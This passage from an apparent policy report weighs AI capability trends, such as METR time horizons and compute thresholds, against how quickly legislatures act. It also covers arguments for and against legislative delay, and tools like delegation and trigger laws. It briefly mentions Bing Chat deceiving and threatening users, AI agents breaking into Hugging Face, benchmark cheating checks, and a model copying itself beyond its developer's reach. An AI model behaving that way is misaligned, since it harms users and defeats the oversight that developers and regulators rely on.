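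Counting releases gives a minor update the same weight as a major advance. METR, the nonprofit whose president testified to the Senate in September, measures something closer to ability. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that a model is likely to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

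1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, an expert usually estimates the length.
2. Each model attempts every task several times, and METR checks the results for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). The horizon is h, since p is one half when t equals h, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

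A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, because AI agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228, METR (2026) found faster recent growth. The horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, with a plausible range of 107 to 161 days, and every 89 days since 2024. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

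The latest update came on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. The new task set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which gives the earlier rate as a doubling every four months.

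The horizon of any single model is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over seven hours. In a March review of its assumptions, METR (2026) judged that the choice of tasks mattered more than the statistical method. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. Since May, it has warned that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

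The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same amount leaves the rate of growth unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check did not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the result.

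### The arithmetic of delay

If the horizon doubles every D months and a law becomes binding L months after its introduction, the tasks models can handle become 2^(L/D) times as long in that time. For a law that takes 24 months, the horizon grows about 11-fold if D is seven months and 64-fold if D is four. METR's range of 107 to 161 days for D gives growth of 23-fold to 114-fold. The 89-day doubling time gives about 300-fold, which mainly shows how sensitive the result is to D.

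METR gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. It gave GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, 61 times as long. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4 and five days after the EU's model rules began to apply, so the horizon had doubled about every five months. While California was passing SB 53 and waiting for it to take effect, the longest horizon on METR's list rose from an hour, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, to more than five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5 in November.

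The 61-fold growth in time horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5 does not mean that GPT-5 is 61 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody has a scale of AI ability on which each step means the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Time horizons aren't such a scale either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's time horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, so much of the 61-fold growth came from these easier gains.

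A 50% success rate is also a low standard for many jobs. At an 80% success rate, Opus 4.6's time horizon was little more than one hour, compared with 12 hours at 50%.

The gap is wider in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from general benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on tasks that staff gave to AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The data left out Anthropic, which has published less, and staff may hand over some tasks that no model could do. Even so, a discrepancy this large should make lawmakers reluctant to treat a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office.

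Models are also weaker where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Recent models did better than those of a year earlier, but reached only "borderline above the bar". Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers during training.

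These limits affect some laws more than others. The growth in models' software ability matters a good deal for a law on cyberattacks or on AI that does AI research. It is a poor guide for a law on biological weapons, for which laboratory trials are more informative.

The calculation also leaves out the changes companies often make before a law becomes binding. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for example, signed the EU's voluntary code before the Commission could fine anyone.

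### Which laws does a new model make obsolete?

To judge whether lawmaking is keeping pace, it is more useful to ask whether a law still applies to the systems and behavior its sponsors had in mind than to count model releases. Most releases create no work for a legislature, and companies choose their own version numbers. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 a month apart. Counting releases also leaves out unreleased models, including one of those that broke into Hugging Face.

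By that test, laws on conduct and liability go out of date slowly. Congress banned deceptive business practices in general terms in 1938, and the ban covers a company that lies about its chatbot, with no amendment for AI. SB 53's duty to follow a published safety framework should last too, because the framework can change with the models. Such laws can still develop gaps, like the one over criminal intent that Paul Ohm described to the Senate.

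Computing thresholds go out of date much faster. EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, when outside estimates put only one or two models above it, including GPT-4. Epoch AI searched developers' recent releases, benchmark leaderboards and the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, and by mid-2025 it had found more than 30 such models from many companies. The EU's duties did not yet apply to any of them.

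Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold of 10^26 to decide which developers had to report to the government. At the time, no known model had reached it. The first model in Epoch AI's dataset to do so is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after Donald Trump revoked the order. California adopted the same threshold that September, and New York, Illinois and South Korea also use it. If past trends continue, Epoch AI expects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws take effect, and over 200 by the start of 2030.

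In the American states, the $500 million revenue test should keep the number of companies with the main duties much smaller than the number of models, so the paperwork will probably stay manageable. A threshold based on training compute can also miss models it ought to catch. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with roughly a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and in January 2025 released a reasoning model built on it, R1, that came close to OpenAI's best on several tests. Developers have also learned to improve answers by using more computing power while a model is working on a question, which a training threshold doesn't count.

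SB 53 partly allows for such changes by counting the computing power a developer uses to modify a model after its first training run. California's Department of Technology must also recommend updates to the definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU's threshold itself and can designate a model below it as having systemic risk.

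Laws that rely on thresholds or lists of dangerous abilities do fall behind new models, but a general duty of care or liability for harm might last through dozens of releases. Letting injured people sue, which Josh Hawley preferred in 2023, has that advantage over a licensing agency, whose staff would have to keep deciding which new models need a license.

### Laws that took days

Congress can move much faster than its AI record suggests. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it expanded surveillance and police powers through the USA PATRIOT Act. Members introduced the final version on 23 October, the House passed it the next day, the Senate followed by 98 votes to 1, and President George W. Bush signed it on 26 October, 45 days after the attacks.

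Congress passed the 2008 bank rescue in 13 days. The Treasury asked for $700 billion on 20 September, five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed. The House rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and share prices plunged. The Senate passed a revised version by 74 to 25 on 1 October, and the House approved it two days later. Senators had put the text into an unrelated bill on mental health coverage introduced in March 2007, so a table based on official introduction dates would show the law taking nearly 19 months to pass.

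The CARES Act, which provided about $2.2 trillion in pandemic relief, took eight days to become law in March 2020. Republican senators introduced their version on 19 March, and the Senate passed the negotiated bill by 96 to 0 on 25 March. The House passed it and President Trump signed it on 27 March.

All three laws had to pass both chambers and faced the same Senate filibuster rule that has stopped other bills, yet each won far more than 60 votes there. This suggests that the pace of lawmaking depends more on agreement than on procedure. The bank rescue is the clearest example because the House reversed its vote within four days, under the same rules, after members saw the consequences of voting no.

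But agreement alone isn't enough to pass a law quickly, as the stalled bill on the government's AI testing center shows. Party leaders also have to want an immediate vote. They did in 2001, 2008 and 2020, because each day of delay did visible harm. Waiting to legislate after the break-in at Hugging Face did no such visible harm.

The emergency laws also took effect quickly because they mostly gave money or powers to agencies that already had the staff to use them. The tax agency began sending CARES Act payments to households about two weeks after Trump signed the law. A law requiring the government to test frontier models would need specialists whom few agencies employ.

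## Is legislative slowness a safeguard or a failure?

Congress passed the bank rescue and the pandemic relief law within days, so it could pass a law on frontier AI quickly if enough members wanted one. Some well-informed people are glad that it hasn't, because they distrust hasty laws in general or early AI laws in particular. Their opponents reply that companies keep developing AI while legislators wait, and that some possible harms would be permanent.

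### The constitutional case for slowness

In early 1788, while New York was deciding whether to ratify the Constitution, James Madison welcomed the proposed Senate in *The Federalist 62* as an extra barrier to bad legislation. (Alexander Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but scholars generally credit Madison.) Madison thought American governments were especially prone to "facility and excess of law-making". He argued that large assemblies gave way to "sudden and violent passions", and that members who served briefly and had other careers made mistakes that later laws had to correct.

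In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton made a similar case for the president's veto as a protection against laws passed "through haste, inadvertence, or design". He acknowledged that a power to stop bad laws can also stop good ones, but argued that the loss of a few good laws would be "amply compensated" by preventing a number of bad ones.

Justice Antonin Scalia made the modern case for legislative slowness in October 2011, when he told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Americans should "learn to love the gridlock". According to the hearing record, *Considering the Role of Judges Under the Constitution of the United States* (2011), he said the Framers had deliberately set power against power. He argued that a minority that a bill would treat unfairly needs to stop it at only one point, so "the legislation that gets out will be good legislation". Scalia also recalled a White House aide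 who noticed that memos to the president never offered the option of doing nothing, though it was often the right one.

Hamilton's comparison of good laws blocked with bad laws prevented works if the two matter about equally, which is a fair assumption for ordinary legislation. But a law that prevented an engineered pandemic would probably do more good than many clumsy reporting rules would do harm, so blocking that one law could outweigh all the harm the veto points had prevented. Hamilton also praised institutions that "keep things in the same state". In 1788 a legislature could more or less do that by passing nothing, but AI models keep changing whether or not Congress legislates.

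Madison's argument about stability may be his most useful one for AI companies. He wrote that constant changes in the law favor "the moneyed few" who can follow them, and that no prudent merchant will enter a new trade if "his plans may be rendered unlawful before they can be executed". Colorado's first AI act is a good modern example, since legislators postponed it and then replaced it before its main duties applied. But federal inaction hasn't produced stability. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's reporting rules within 15 months, and in June 2026 export controls led Anthropic to cut off every user of two of its models. A statute would probably have changed less often than the orders issued in its absence. Madison conceded that his check on legislation "may in some instances be injurious as well as beneficial".

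Neither essay defends the Senate's 60-vote threshold, which comes from Senate rules, not the Constitution. In *The Federalist 22*, Hamilton complained that requiring more than a majority lets the smaller number overrule the larger. The Framers' arguments therefore support two chambers and a veto much better than the filibuster.

At the 2011 hearing, Herb Kohl, a Wisconsin Democrat, told Scalia that about nine in ten Americans were dissatisfied because Congress couldn't get anything done. Scalia agreed that gridlock could at some point become "unbearable, dysfunctional", but blamed most of the dissatisfaction on poor civic education. He said that laws pass more easily in France and England, and that policy there swings between extremes when the majority changes.

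Scalia's claim about quality is the weakest part of the case. The obstacles stopped a bill on the government's AI testing center that a committee had approved unanimously, but they did not stop the final version of the USA PATRIOT Act from becoming law three days after its introduction. Bills get through when members agree on them and their leaders consider them urgent. If Congress does nothing about AI until a disaster, it may then legislate with the passion that Madison feared.

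### Careful, or merely slow?

In *Principles of Legislation*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2006) argues that lawmakers should take their time. He compares lawmaking to marriage in the Book of Common Prayer, which people should enter soberly, and warns of the injustice that "poorly conceived or hastily enacted legislation" may do. He was thinking partly of his native New Zealand, which has a single legislative chamber and a procedure called "urgency" that the government can use to hurry bills through.

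Waldron returned to this problem in a 2008 lecture, which the Maxim Institute's *Parliamentary Recklessness* (2008) summarizes. He argued that careful debate matters even to people who will never agree about the result, because it helps them trust the process. New Zealand had removed "safeguard after safeguard", he said, and defended each removal by pointing to another country that managed without that safeguard. Scoop's *International Expert Warns New Zealand’s Law-Making Process Is In Grave Danger* (2008) quotes his complaint that nobody counted how many safeguards had gone.

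Congress has the opposite problem. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on testing AI models spent its first year in committee without a vote. Members did not amend it or debate its definition of superintelligence in a markup during that time. Waldron's principles would support a slow and thorough markup, but they do not support leaving a bill untouched.

Stephen Breyer, who testified beside Scalia, also urged patience. He described new issues "bubbling up" as citizens, the police and civil liberties groups argue about them. Congress then holds hearings and perhaps passes a statute or gives the job to an agency, changing its mind several times. He said the Supreme Court should step in only when the matter settles. He was explaining why judges should wait, and he assumed that legislators would be trying things out in the meantime.

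### Early rules that miss their target

Waiting would make sense if the first AI laws were likely to be bad ones. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example from 2010, when the biologist Craig Venter announced a cell with a genome designed on a computer. Congress held a hearing, and commentators feared that amateurs would soon make new diseases at home. A few years later, the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, found that most amateur biologists were still learning the basics.

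Guha and colleagues compare this to the alarm over AI and biological weapons. In 2023 researchers at MIT reported that chatbots had, within an hour, suggested four possible pandemic pathogens to students without scientific training and explained how to make them. The story spread widely, but Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. If the dangerous information is already public, a law restricting language models will do little good, and controls on laboratories and suppliers of raw materials might do more.

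The research behind Stanford HAI's brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* evaluates proposed rules by whether obeying them would reduce the harm at a reasonable cost, and whether anyone can obey them at all. Many proposals would require developers to put a hidden mark in everything their models write, although experts dispute whether this works reliably for text. Registration may use criteria that don't track risk, and a disclosure rule needs officials who can tell whether a disclosure is true. According to the brief, a licensing system would take months or years to set up because it needs an agency and agreed tests. It might also hold back useful safety research by smaller organizations and leave the market to a few rich companies.

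AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* adds that government approval would give "a false sense of security", because even developers with full access to their models can't predict every failure. Large companies can also absorb the cost of approval more easily than start-ups. The commentary suggests that this is why economists were less surprised than most people when Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023.

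These are good reasons to be wary of licensing, but they are weaker against the bills legislators have written since. The revenue thresholds in the state laws exempt start-ups from most duties. Altman has since opposed federal approval before release, which is hard to explain if approval mainly protects companies like his. And testing can be useful without proving a model safe, because it can reveal a dangerous flaw even if others remain hidden.

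The biological comparison has held up fairly well for novices, as the 2025 laboratory trial suggests, but it doesn't extend to other dangers, such as launching thousands of agents at another company's computers, which nobody can do with Wikipedia. Guha and colleagues end with advice on how the government could design better rules, rather than recommending that it do nothing. They deliberately leave out whether Congress would pass such rules.

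Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, objects to treating AI developers as "guilty until proven innocent" of harms that are still hypothetical. He calls this the European model and believes it has undermined innovation and investment in Europe. He thinks Congress should pass narrow laws based on transparency, best practices and targeted liability. For example, he argues that Congress has long failed to pass a general privacy law, though both parties wanted one, because a single large bill gave them too much to disagree about.

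Thierer's evidence from Europe is hard to assess. European AI companies already trailed American ones when the EU's rules for AI models began to apply in August 2025, so those rules can't have caused most of the gap, though older rules on data and products may have contributed. His advice about narrow bills is more persuasive, but it is an argument for a different kind of law, and much of what he would accept is also in the bills that have stalled.

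### The race with China

The most influential objection to federal rules is that they would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free. Ted Cruz announced the Senate's May 2025 hearing on AI by saying that America needed to "find ways to remove restraints on the AI supply chain". If advanced AI turns out to be decisive in war, losing the lead could itself be a catastrophe, and a law that slowed American companies by a year might cause that loss. Advocates of regulation have to weigh that risk too.

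The argument is stronger the more a law would slow development. A ban on superintelligence or a cap on computing power would slow it a great deal, while a duty to report break-ins by AI agents would take a frontier developer very little time. Some duties would help protect the lead, particularly those on guarding model weights, because a rival could otherwise catch up by stealing a model.

China also regulates AI more than the phrase "AI race" suggests. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) lists 15 measures that help governments learn about AI risks and records which countries had them in February 2025. By its count, the EU had nine in full, China had three (registration of models, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers) and the United States had one (a testing institute). Chinese rules are largely about controlling what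 people can read and publish, so they are a poor model for preventing catastrophes. But they show that a government can require registration and still compete in AI.

### Do existing law and the courts already apply?

Opponents of new AI laws often point out that fraud, negligence and computer crime are already illegal. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review essay on the legal scholar Matthijs Maas's work, supports part of this view. It contrasts AI, which mostly speeds up and changes activities that already fall under some court or regulator, with space travel and the early internet, which opened areas where hardly any law existed. It also treats early attempts to regulate the internet as a warning against overreaching. Guha and colleagues also think some demands for AI regulation would be better met by fixing other laws.

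This is probably right for most uses of AI, such as lending, hiring and medicine. It fits frontier risks less well, because courts act after someone has suffered harm, and no company could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars. Even for smaller harms, plaintiffs' record is poor. Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a legal scholar, writes that they "have had little success challenging technology companies in court".

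Waldron has a deeper objection to leaving lawmaking to judges. Courts do make law, but they do not admit it, and their procedures and staff suit a different task. In *Representative Lawmaking* (2009), he argues that people should be able to see where lawmaking happens so they know where to direct their demands. A legislature of hundreds may be noisy and unsophisticated, but at least its members argue about the merits of a rule. A judge asked whether a developer was negligent has to present the choice of rule as an interpretation of older cases.

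When Congress passes nothing, then, judges and presidents still make rules, and voters have more trouble holding anyone responsible for them.

### Who makes the rules in the meantime?

Developers also make rules. They decide when a model is safe enough to release, what it will refuse to do and how much outsiders may learn about it. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) draws on the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's observation that the design of a technology regulates behavior as a law does, often without legislators noticing. On this view, a slow legislature leaves decisions that affect everyone to a handful of companies, so its slowness isn't neutral between regulation and freedom.

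Defenders of slowness can answer that companies respond faster than Congress. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April 2026 when no law required it to, and customers, insurers and the press punish recklessness. Companies can also correct a bad internal policy quickly, but they can loosen a good one just as fast, and a company that takes extra care has to worry about competitors that don't. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the government to help pace AI development, which suggests that many insiders don't think the companies will manage it alone.

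### Harms that nobody can undo

Legislators usually fix their mistakes after seeing the results, which works when harm builds up gradually and people can repair it. Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, argues that harm from AI may not build up gradually, because simply training larger models on more data has produced abilities that developers did not expect, and social harms can appear just as suddenly. A good safety record is only limited reassurance. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch, and that the earlier successes had helped engineers discount the warnings.

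In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the MIT economists Koh and Sanguanmoo model how fast to scale up a technology when nobody knows whether it is beneficial or harmful. People can learn which it is by scaling it up, or by holding it at its present scale while time passes. Scaling up is risky because in the model it cannot be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits. The company in charge gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so left alone it will tend to move too fast.

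They propose an adaptive speed limit:

1. At each date, the regulator uses what it knows to choose the largest scale it would pick if it controlled the technology itself. That scale becomes the cap.
2. The company may go up to the cap or stay below it, but not above it.
3. As time passes and use of the technology reveals more, the regulator raises the cap or leaves it where it is.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows and however far its interests differ from the public's. Under slightly stricter assumptions, it is also the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later.

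In the model, waiting is valuable because development also pauses, which preserves the option of stopping if bad news arrives. People often confuse this with congressional delay, during which developers keep scaling and the country takes on the risks of learning by doing without anyone having chosen to. The model also requires a regulator to measure the scale of the technology and adjust the cap as evidence comes in. No legislature can do this by passing a new statute each time, and the theorems do not show that a real agency would do it well.

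### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why it is hard for governments to control a technology at the right time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his summary: "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, people and businesses have come to depend on the technology, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

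Supporters of waiting can use the dilemma to stress how little anyone knows early on, while supporters of acting can use it to stress how hard it is to change course later. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* applies the second point to generative AI, noting that many of its risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

It may already be too late for some kinds of control. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) contrasts AI with stem cell research, which developed slowly enough for ethical debate to come before wide use. AI is now so widespread, the paper argues, that strict regulation would mostly shut down good uses such as scientific research, while wasteful or malicious uses would continue. This is a strong argument against withdrawing chatbots that a billion people use, but a much weaker one against rules for systems that companies have not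 finished building, such as fully automated AI researchers, because no hospital or school depends on them yet. The best time to regulate therefore differs between AI systems, and regulating the ones that frighten witnesses most may still cause fairly little disruption.

Collingridge, who did not think the dilemma was hopeless, favored ways of governing that adapt as evidence arrives. A legislature following that advice would look for measures that it can learn from and easily reverse.

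### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers have argued about how much evidence a legislature should have before it acts. In 2024, a group of 17 led by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University called for "evidence-based" AI policy and wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" measures. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first frontier-model bill, he asked for risk management "rooted in science and fact". Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further about artificial general intelligence, writing that "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions".

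Casper and colleagues, who quote all of these people, agree that evidence is indispensable, but they object that a high bar for evidence favors risks that are easy to see and measure, and that companies control much of the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an account of what went wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down, because an injured person's lawyer can use the documents in court.

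Demands for more evidence have also served as a delaying tactic. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by printing three unattributed pleas for caution and inviting readers to guess the subject of each. The pleas come from 1965 testimony on tobacco, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter about AI by members of Congress. They also quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay."

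The tobacco comparison is only partly fair. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was denying it. Much of the evidence about AI catastrophes doesn't exist yet, and AI executives have been unusually willing to say their product could be dangerous. Casper and colleagues also complain that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The article should have disclosed those ties, but the omission doesn't make its argument wrong.

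"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" usefully distinguishes two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how they do it and what they must document, like a nutrition label. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to pass a process rule sooner, because process rules produce evidence. The 15 measures the paper checked for are all process rules, including incident reports, outside risk assessments and whistleblower protection. The paper also responds to the worry that such rules will lead to stricter regulation, arguing that if the information persuades legislators to go further, that is how evidence-based policy should work.

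Supporters of process rules underestimate how hard they are to carry out. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible", but Guha and colleagues found that even disclosure rules need skilled officials and sometimes information that nobody can collect. A process rule can also fail to produce the information it is meant to collect. California requires incident reports, but its emergency office decided that the Hugging Face breach didn't need one.

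By July 2025 the two camps had moved closer. All 17 researchers, with three new colleagues, argued that limited evidence did not justify inaction. They urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more public disclosure, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers from legal threats. Almost all of these measures fall within Casper and colleagues' list. The two camps still disagree about when a government may stop a company because of a plausible but undemonstrated danger. The FRONTIER Act would give that decision to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model on preliminary evidence.

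### A simple model of waiting

Some of this argument is about quantities, and a little arithmetic shows which ones matter. Suppose a legislature could pass a law now or wait T months and pass a better one. Waiting pays if

Δq·B > λ·T·r·H

The left side is the expected gain from waiting. Δq is how much waiting lowers the chance of passing a bad law, and B is the damage a bad law would do. The right side is the expected loss from waiting. λ is the chance each month of the harm the law is meant to prevent, so λ·T is roughly the chance that it happens during a delay of T months. r is the share of that risk the law would avert, and H is the size of the loss if the harm happens.

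Nobody has measured the quantities in this example, so the numbers are illustrative. Suppose a bad law would cost $100 billion and waiting 24 months cuts the chance of passing one by 30 percentage points. The expected gain from waiting is then 0.3 × $100 billion, or $30 billion. Suppose also that the harm the law is meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion, about a third of a year's American economic output, and that the law would avert a quarter of the risk. If the chance of the harm is 0.1% a month, the expected cost of waiting is 0.001 × 24 × 0.25 × $10 trillion, or $60 billion, and the legislature should act now. If the chance is 0.02% a month, the cost is $12 billion, and it should wait. The gain and the cost are equal at 0.05% a month, or about 0.6% a year.

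The table starts from those figures and changes one or two at a time.

| Assumptions | Gain from waiting | Price of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm has a 0.1% chance a month | $30 billion | $60 billion | Act |
| Harm has a 0.02% chance a month | $30 billion | $12 billion | Wait |
| 0.02% a month at first, doubling every six months | $30 billion | $45 billion | Act |
| 0.1% a month, but the harm costs only $1 trillion | $30 billion | $6 billion | Wait |
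| 0.02% a month, and repeal limits a bad law's cost to $20 billion | $6 billion | $12 billion | Act |
| 0.02% a month; a disclosure law whose failure costs $1 billion and which averts 2% of the risk | $0.3 billion | $0.96 billion | Act |

The last row shows Casper and colleagues' distinction in numbers. A process rule may prevent very little harm, but a mistaken one does so little damage that waiting is rarely worthwhile. A strict licensing law could cost the economy a great deal, so passing it early is justified only if the estimated danger is much higher.

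Whether waiting is worthwhile also depends on how long it lasts. If a legislature could learn nearly everything useful in six months, the cost of waiting at 0.1% a month would fall to $15 billion, and the delay would be worthwhile. But Congress has limited control over the length of its delays, which depends heavily on elections and the filibuster.

The model assumes that an early law and a late one would avert the same share of the risk. If the later law instead averted 30%, and the danger continued at 0.1% a month for another eight years, the extra protection would be worth $48 billion, enough to make waiting the better choice even in the first row. That advantage disappears if legislators can pass the early law and improve it later. The model also omits the benefit of losing less ground to China and the possibility that a weak law makes people complacent.

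It can also be abused. Someone who sets H high enough, for example by counting human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, can make waiting look foolish however small the probability. The same reasoning would justify emergency laws against almost anything imaginable, so an honest user has to defend the probability as well as the loss.

### Where the two sides part

The biggest disagreement is over how likely the harm is, and a few years without a catastrophe won't settle it. If a witness puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and a skeptic puts it at 0.1%, then on the figures above, waiting costs $50 billion by the witness's estimate and $5 billion by the skeptic's, so the witness should favor acting now and the skeptic should favor waiting.

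Whether anyone can reverse the harm matters nearly as much. A legislature can wait and see about chatbots that give bad tax advice, because it can compensate people and change the rules later. It can't safely wait for someone to release a pathogen or for a model to copy itself beyond its developer's reach, because those remedies wouldn't reverse the harm. People who argue about "AI regulation" in general often have different harms in mind, so both sides may be right about the ones they are considering.

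Waiting has a mixed record of improving laws. The EU's experience supports waiting, because the duties it wrote first are the ones it has postponed. California's second bill also benefited from an expert report that the first one lacked. But Congress has heard testimony for more than three years and still lacks basic facts, such as how many incidents companies have kept secret. Legislators learn little from waiting alone. It helps most when someone uses the time to collect evidence, which for AI would probably require a law.

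Repealing a law can be as hard in Congress as passing it. Members of both parties have complained for years about Section 230, which dates from 1996 and still protects online platforms, while Colorado replaced its AI act within two years. This difference is the best reason for Congress to be more careful than a state. A legislature can limit the harm from its mistakes by writing an end date into a law, as Hawley and Blumenthal did with their seven-year testing program. A skeptic who thinks the danger is small then risks much less by voting yes.

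## Can a legislature prepare to act faster?

A slow legislature can do some of its work in advance in several ways, such as writing an end date into a law. Some of these methods give legislators better information about AI, and some let them pass a law while they still disagree. Others make it harder to block a vote or allow an official to act without one.

### Letting an agency write the details

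Congress often sets a goal in a statute and leaves an agency to write and update the rules. In 1984, for example, chemists were evading the drug laws by slightly altering banned molecules, so Congress let the attorney general temporarily ban a new substance on 30 days' notice, without the usual full scientific review. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991. When traffickers kept changing the structure of fentanyl, the Drug Enforcement Administration stopped listing the variants one at a time and, in February 2018, banned the whole family. Congress extended the ban repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. The ban covered untested substances, some of which may be harmless or medically useful, and scientists complained that it hindered their research.

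An AI law could work in a similar way, with an agency adding new kinds of model as they appear. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. A new under secretary of commerce would have "narrow" power to write rules, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), and 180 days to produce three sets of rules, including minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. That timetable is ambitious. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that 16 federal rules it reviewed had taken about four years on average.

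Agencies have also lost an advantage in court. For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. An agency that applies an old law to a new kind of AI can no longer count on judges to accept its reading.

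The ruling still lets Congress give an agency discretion openly, for instance by telling it to define a term or by using a flexible word such as "reasonable". A court then checks that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. An AI statute would therefore be safer if it told an official to define "frontier model" than if it left the phrase vague. The kill switch bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran does something like this. But legislators who disagree often settle on vague wording and leave the agency to interpret it. After *Loper Bright* a judge will interpret it instead, so legislators have to agree on more at the start.

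Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency has also needed clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, which some AI rules would be. Congress can cancel a new rule by a simple majority in each chamber, with no filibuster, if the president agrees. It did so once before 2017 and 16 times in 2017 and 2018.

Even a secure legal power needs staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework that would make the government's testing center evaluate every frontier model before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement would be effective only if the center could keep up with every new model. The framework relies on a private assessment industry that would have to be built from scratch. The institute thought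 government testers might be faster and more independent, since they would have only about five frontier developers to cover.

Delegation saves Congress from having to agree again each time the technology changes. It does nothing to help members agree the first time.

### Laws that wait for a condition

A trigger law is a law passed in advance whose duties begin when a stated condition is met. The best-known American examples concern abortion. Thirteen states passed bans that would apply if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, and when it did so in June 2022, some of them took effect the same day. The ruling was public, so nobody had to argue about whether the condition had been met.

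Other conditions are harder to write. Under a 1970 law, workers get extra weeks of unemployment benefits when their state's jobless rate is high and has risen enough over the previous two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, rates stayed high but stopped rising, so states were about to lose the benefits while many people were still out of work. In December 2010 Congress had to let states look back three years instead. A trigger for AI that compared new models with last year's could fail in the same way if progress were fast but steady.

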